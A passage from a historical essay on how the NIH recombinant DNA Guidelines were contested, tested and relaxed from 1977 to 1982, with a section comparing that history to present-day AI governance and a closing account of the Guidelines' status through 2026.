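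Fredrickson gave more weight to the scientists. They and their organizations appealed strongly to Congress, and the legislators' enthusiasm cooled steadily through 1977 and 1978. At the June 1977 Gordon Conference, 137 participants signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. By then scientists could also cite new evidence that *E. coli* K-12 was safer than people had feared.

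These explanations fit together. The bills were complicated and needed time, and the delay helped their opponents because the danger looked smaller every month. On 26 October 1977 the majority leader, Robert Byrd, had S. 1217 set aside on the Senate calendar. *Science* had reported the UCSF breach less than four weeks earlier, but even a public violation at a leading university did not get the bill passed.

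Fredrickson's position on legislation is less clear than some accounts suggest. The National Library of Medicine describes him as insisting on guidelines rather than laws, because scientists accepted them more readily and the NIH could revise them faster. Yet he chaired the committee that asked for a statute, and he defended its proposals before both houses in the spring of 1977. By November he was treating the absence of a law, in his diary, as the position he had to protect. A few months later, according to Zimmerman, he personally endorsed the interim bill as "the most promising solution yet proposed". After the Guidelines were revised, he hoped that nobody would try to revive the legislation, because "medieval features" of the first bills kept reappearing in later ones.

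Fredrickson's position changed partly because he was speaking for his department. The other changes are consistent if he wanted one national standard, close to the NIH's own, that towns could not tighten. The Library reports that his staff drafted only the most modest of the twelve bills, a temporary measure meant mainly to override local rules. He could support a law that did little else, but Congress was always likely to add more.

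### Companies without a law

Sources disagree about what happened to private laboratories after the bills failed. According to the National Library of Medicine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies used their powers to compel these laboratories to follow the Guidelines. Documents from the time do not support this. When the NIH issued its revised rules in December 1978, Califano asked the regulatory agencies to use their existing powers to extend the Guidelines to private research. Fredrickson, writing soon afterwards, said only that this had been "helpful in exploring an alternative to a new law". The FDA announced on 22 December that it intended to propose regulations.

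Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists that announcement but no FDA rule following it. Writing three and a half years after the announcement, she reported that most companies had decided to comply with the Guidelines voluntarily. The only binding rules specific to recombinant DNA that she describes for companies were those of several states and towns.

Companies began complying voluntarily early on, and by March 1977 the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association had adopted the Guidelines as its standard for safe research. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) concludes that companies apparently always complied, and more rigorously than most universities. They had more money to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply. Even the academics at Asilomar had worried about being sued,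 and a company had more to lose from an accident.

It is plausible that companies always followed the rules, but no one could have known that. The NIH struggled to find out what its own grantees were doing, and it had no right to inspect companies. It is safer to say that no company became known for breaking the rules. The bills in Congress may also have encouraged compliance, since a visible violation in 1977 or 1978 would have been a strong argument for passing one.

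A company that asked the RAC to review its plans also risked disclosing them, because the committee worked in public and government-held documents came under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets, but Latker noted that two national advisory bodies had found this protection unpredictable for scientific information. S. 1217 as introduced would have required companies to submit their research plans but did not address this problem.

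The House's *Recombinant DNA Act* (H.R. 7897, 1977) would have exempted research hypotheses, designs and protocols from disclosure. HEW would normally have had to give a company 30 days' notice before releasing anything the company had marked confidential, and an official who deliberately leaked protected material could have gone to prison for a year. The bill failed, and Fredrickson still listed the NIH's limited ability to protect such data as an unsolved problem after the 1978 revision. The system's openness had made it credible to the public, but it also gave companies a reason to stay out.

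Patents offered another possible way to regulate private laboratories. In November 1974, Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic techniques, which commercial users would need a licence to use. Yi recounts that the university presented the patent partly as a way to control the technology for safety, but he sees little sign of effective regulation in the commercial competition that followed.

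Congress made one more attempt at legislation in January 1980, when Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced S. 2234. The bill, which did not pass, would only have required people not covered by the Guidelines to notify HEW of what they were doing.

### AI developers and the missing grant

Grace wrote her case study to find out what Asilomar could teach people trying to reduce the risks of AI. She credits informal pressure with much of Asilomar's success, since scientists observed the moratorium without enforcement. But she also lists as factors the threat of legislation and the cooperation of funders, which forced almost all biological researchers to follow the Guidelines. Paul Berg told her that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved.

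*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer 2024), emphasizes the consensus among recombinant DNA researchers. They were a small community that broadly agreed on the risks, and trusted bodies could turn their shared norms into rules. AI researchers have no such agreement, and developers ignored a 2023 call for a pause. That difference matters. Vermeer also writes that private companies lead development in both fields, but they did not lead recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, when most of the money was federal. Leading AI developers rely on private money, as the drug companies did in 1977. A government contract could carry safety conditions as a grant does, but a company with enough other money can turn the contract down.

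Vermeer suggests looking for physical things to control, such as specialized computing hardware, because software and model weights are much harder to contain. The US government has since taken a different approach, with an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework giving it access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

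HEW had a similar option in section 361. According to Zimmerman, officials had concluded by early 1978 that it would work legally, but many considered it a bad precedent for regulating other activities. The Commerce Department was less hesitant and has also been less open. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, whereas the NIH had published more than 4,000 pages of records on the Guidelines by 1978.

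## How the rules were tested and relaxed, 1977 to 1982

When the NIH issued the Guidelines in June 1976, it promised to revise them often but set out no procedure for revision. Fredrickson counts this omission among the agency's own mistakes. Nobody had the discretion to settle a doubtful interpretation or make a minor change, and the rules stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced.

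The NIH left out a procedure for revising the Guidelines because Fredrickson thought that copying the slow, formal steps of regulatory agencies would make it harder to keep up with new information. But the omission itself made keeping up harder, because opponents could attack any change as improper, and due process became the focus of their campaign against the research. In his foreword to the memoir, Walters suggests that proposals to revise the Guidelines may have looked like attempts to violate a fixed code.

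Fredrickson thought the rules needed revision within six months. Molecular biologists had written them without enough help from specialists in infection, who better understood how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. He also thought the drafters should have taken more care over viral DNA, the list of banned experiments, and organisms that already exchange DNA in nature. The RAC began a new draft in January 1977.

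### Falmouth and the polyoma experiments

In June 1977, specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review old and new evidence on K-12 and its vectors. They agreed that inserting foreign DNA in the laboratory could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. The strain survived poorly in the human gut. It would have to regain the ability to settle there, compete with the resident bacteria, cause disease and spread to other people before it could cause an epidemic. One or two inserted genes would not give it all of those traits.

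This dealt with the most frightening possibility, but a bacterium that cannot spread might still pass a gene to a hardier one before it dies, or make something harmful inside the person who swallowed it. The workshop also mostly pooled existing knowledge of K-12. Nobody had yet put plainly dangerous DNA into the bacterium and tested the result in animals.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, planned to test whether viral DNA could escape from a bacterium and start an infection. They chose polyoma, a virus that can give mice tumours. It infects mice so easily that if viral DNA could escape and cause an infection, it ought to do so in them. Rowe, Martin and their colleagues joined polyoma DNA to plasmids and phages, put the hybrids into weakened E. coli K-12, and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The team had to work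 in a P4 laboratory because nobody yet knew how dangerous the experiment was.

The results appeared in *Science* in March 1979. Mice that swallowed or were injected with bacteria carrying the plasmid hybrids did not become infected. Injecting phages that carried two joined copies of the viral DNA infected some mice, though much less readily than the virus itself did.

European scientists ran a similar test, described in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025). A committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, planned it in February 1976. The work took two years and involved laboratories in London and at Porton Down, the British centre for research on dangerous microbes. The original plan was to put bacteria carrying polyoma DNA into mice, but the results Cassata and de Chadarevian report come from mouse cells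 in culture, which test the danger to an animal less directly. None of the hybrids was as infectious as polyoma DNA alone, and most were much less so.

Neither team had published when the revised Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. Their results could support further relaxation, but the NIH had made the first large reductions without them.

### The impact statement and the lawsuits

The Rowe-Martin experiment also ended up in court. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must determine whether a planned action will significantly affect the environment and, if so, publish an environmental impact statement. Agencies were used to writing such statements for dams. In the spring of 1976 the NIH learned that it could be accused of breaking the law if it issued the Guidelines without one.

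Fredrickson called applying the National Environmental Policy Act to the conjectural hazards of laboratory research "a nightmare". HEW's procedures for carrying out the act were ambiguous, and finalizing a draft environmental impact statement could take years, so he issued the rules first. The NIH published its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) on 9 September, eleven weeks after the rules. The final version followed in October 1977, with 147 pages of text and 438 pages of appendices.

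By then opponents had brought two suits against the NIH, both in May 1977. The environmental group Friends of the Earth asked one federal court to stop all recombinant DNA research. In *Mack v. Califano*, the plaintiff asked a different court to block the Rowe-Martin study. The government used the final impact statement in its defence, and in March 1978 the court refused the injunction, finding that the NIH had "taken a hard look" at the possible consequences.

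The court was judging only whether the NIH had considered the risks properly, which is a lower standard than being right about them. Fredrickson had taken a risk by refusing to wait for the statement, but it was finished in time to defend the experiment. If the plaintiff had won, the NIH would have lost its best chance to find out whether the fears behind the suit were justified.

### From the first draft to the Libassi hearing

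In September 1977 the RAC gave Fredrickson a complete rewrite of the Guidelines, which he published for comment. RAC members defended it at a two-day hearing that December. Most critics objected to the process, but some strongly challenged the containment levels.

John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, came to argue that the American rules were too strict, especially for DNA from animal viruses. His example was an experiment with adenovirus DNA that French authorities had approved in a P3 laboratory, when the Guidelines would have required P4. The *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies still barred in the United States. The NIH accepted Tooze's proposal for a joint review.

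Tooze organized the review with Rowe and Martin at Ascot, in England, from 27 to 29 January 1978. Selected virologists from the United States and six European countries took part. They concluded that cloning viral DNA was no riskier than handling the infectious virus or its DNA, and in most cases less risky, and they recommended much lower containment for most viruses. Their argument was sensible, since researchers already handled those viruses under known precautions. But it would partly take experiments to determine whether a gut bacterium could carry viral DNA somewhere the virus would not normally go, and the polyoma results were not yet available.

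The draft then went to HEW, where it met more trouble than the original had. Califano's staff wanted to know how every relevant law and administrative practice applied to it, and environmental groups were campaigning for more procedural safeguards. On 28 July 1978 the department published a revised proposal with an environmental impact assessment. Peter Libassi, HEW's general counsel, chaired another hearing on 15 September. Fredrickson and his staff, who called themselves the "Kitchen RAC", went through the testimony and 170 letters, and met separately with environmentalists, drug companies, other research agencies and members of local biosafety committees.

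Libassi's review led to changes in the RAC's role and membership. Previously, the committee had dealt mainly with technical questions, while a separate advisory committee to the NIH director had considered policy. The new RAC did both and had more members from outside science. The secretary of HEW, instead of the NIH director, now appointed its members. These changes reduced the NIH's control over its own adviser and partly answered the objection that scientists were writing rules for themselves.

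Fredrickson thought the review had added only a few weeks and a modest amount of procedure, and that even the most fervent dissident could no longer complain that nobody had consulted the public. On 16 December 1978, Califano's office received a telegram, supposedly from the Vatican, announcing "Habemus regimen recombinatum."

### What changed in 1979

The revised Guidelines exempted many experiments, including work with DNA outside any organism or virus, DNA that came entirely from a single virus or plasmid, and DNA that researchers returned to the species it came from. They also exempted combinations of DNA from certain species that already exchange genes in nature.

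The new rules lowered containment requirements for many of the remaining experiments. For viral DNA, the NIH adopted the Ascot recommendations with few changes. According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, the rules also suggested shifting the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions.

The rules finally included a procedure for changing them, and for eliminating them once they were no longer needed. They also gave universities more responsibility by letting local committees, which had mainly certified facilities, approve most permitted experiments before work began. Fredrickson thought responsibility belonged at the local level, but he believed scientists' early resistance to local control had made the balance hard to restore.

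The change did not satisfy everyone who wanted fewer restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the earliest advocates of caution, worried at the start of 1979 that the NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly and that the RAC was coming to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. In January 1980 the NIH moved most experiments in K-12 to the lowest containment level. The next month, EMBO's committee called for "a radical simplification" that would separate the few experiments with a plausible hazard from the vast majority without one.

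### The proposal to make the rules voluntary

In 1980 and 1981 some scientists went further and proposed abolishing the RAC and its supporting office, and turning the remaining Guidelines into a voluntary code. According to Walters, several of the Asilomar organizers supported these proposals. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed one version with Allan Campbell, another biologist on the committee.

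Their position was consistent with Asilomar, whose organizers had called the containment levels interim from the start. If most experiments were harmless, applying for permission wasted time. But a purely voluntary code would have removed the funding condition that made researchers comply.

Fredrickson and Ray Thornton, a former congressman who now chaired the RAC, preferred to relax the rules further but keep the committee to advise scientists and reassure the public and policymakers. This reassurance mattered in practice because Congress and the towns had shown in 1977 what they might do if they lost confidence in the NIH. Fredrickson left office in 1981, but the revised Guidelines that the NIH issued in April 1982 followed this course. They were much simpler and still mandatory for NIH grantees. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* sums up the changes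 of these years as less central administration, less duplicate review and more exemptions.

The RAC had also drawn up safety standards for large-scale industrial production and reviewed plans that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted voluntarily. Fredrickson urged members to accept this role until the FDA and other agencies could develop their own expertise.

### New evidence or pressure

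Fredrickson explains the relaxation mainly by what scientists had learned. In his account, the 1976 rules reflected ignorance about infection, experts corrected it, and the NIH relaxed the rules once it had dealt with the procedural obstacles. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), gives much more weight to lobbying by scientists and to commercial and international competition. In her account, the evidence gave officials grounds for a decision that powerful groups already wanted.

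The chronology gives Wright a good deal of support. The RAC began its revision five months before Falmouth, and the NIH lowered containment for viral DNA before either polyoma team had published. EMBO's committee had decided by February 1976 that the American rules should be "the upper limit of stringency necessary", at the meeting where it planned its risk experiments. Charles Weissmann, a committee member, passed that view to the NIH within days. Cassata and de Chadarevian write that EMBO conceived the experiments partly to reduce regulatory constraints. Wright also points out that Britain's official advisory group on genetic manipulation received no official invitation to Ascot.

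Commercial pressure is harder to trace in the revision itself. The groups the NIH consulted in late 1978 included both drug companies and environmentalists. The commercial interest is clearer after 1979. Walters reports that Fredrickson, who had directed the NIH, was satisfied in retrospect that the RAC, a safety committee, had helped prevent delays in moving from the laboratory to the manufacturing plant.

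The people who favored relaxing the rules had an interest in doing so, but they could still be right. The poor survival of E. coli K-12 in the gut, discussed at Falmouth, was a real finding. The polyoma experiments, which could have shown that lowering the containment levels was a mistake, mostly supported the decision. Other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, but that does not settle whether relaxing them was right, because those countries relied on the same evidence and also feared falling behind.

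Evidence probably explains why the relaxation was defensible and why it lasted, but much of its timing was due to pressure. This was especially so for viral DNA, where the NIH acted on the judgement of virologists who wanted to do the experiments. In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, written shortly after these changes, the NIH official Bernard Talbot still called the risks "hypothetical".

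### How much time the research lost

Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC set recombinant DNA research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". He gives no calculation. Four and a half years passed between the 1974 letter and the revised rules, but most research did not stop for nearly that long. The moratorium covered only some experiments and lasted seven months, and laboratories kept cloning genes under the 1976 rules. UCSF had the rat insulin gene by the spring of 1977. Two or three years seems a reasonable guess for the whole field, though it may be too high.

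The estimate is too low for some kinds of work. An American who wanted to clone DNA from an animal virus but had no access to a P4 laboratory could have lost most of the four and a half years, while a French competitor went ahead in a P3 room. The estimate also leaves out financial costs. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility that soon became obsolete because the rules had changed.

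The scientists' caution caused only part of the delay. The RAC had its revision ready in September 1977, but new rules did not take effect for another sixteen months. The virus meetings took some of that time, and hearings and departmental review took much of the rest. Walters himself thinks Califano's activism and the threat of legislation may have slowed the process. Any estimate of the delay also depends on what would have happened without the Guidelines. If towns would otherwise have written conflicting rules, as Fredrickson feared, the Guidelines may have saved time overall.

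### The RAC and the Guidelines since 1982

With laboratory safety largely settled, the RAC turned to gene therapy. From the mid-1980s it set standards for putting recombinant DNA into patients and reviewed proposals in public. The FDA took over the regulatory decisions in the 1990s, and the RAC's oversight role ended on 26 April 2019 (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2021). Its successor committee advised on emerging biotechnologies but did not review individual proposals. The committee's members learned in May 2025 that the government was closing it (Finch and Gostin, *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, 2026). The committee last met on 29 September 2025.

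Both committees have ended, but the Guidelines are still in force, though the NIH plans to replace them. On 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy covering research with all biohazards to human health, including natural pathogens and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms. According to the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would remain a condition of funding and would take effect six months after the final version appeared. Comments were open until 19 October, so the Guidelines should remain in force into 2027.

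The draft continues the shift towards local control that began in 1979. A local committee currently needs the NIH's approval to lower the containment for any project. The NIH (2026) proposes to require approval only for the first request involving agents in the two most dangerous groups. Institutions would also have to post all their incident reports on public websites. Outsiders now have to request these reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

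The government has become stricter about the most dangerous experiments. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment. On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the suspension into a ban on federal funding. Institutions and researchers who fail to recognize and report such work can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Laboratories without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require a statute. Fredrickson's interagency committee had told Califano much the same about recombinant DNA in March 1977.
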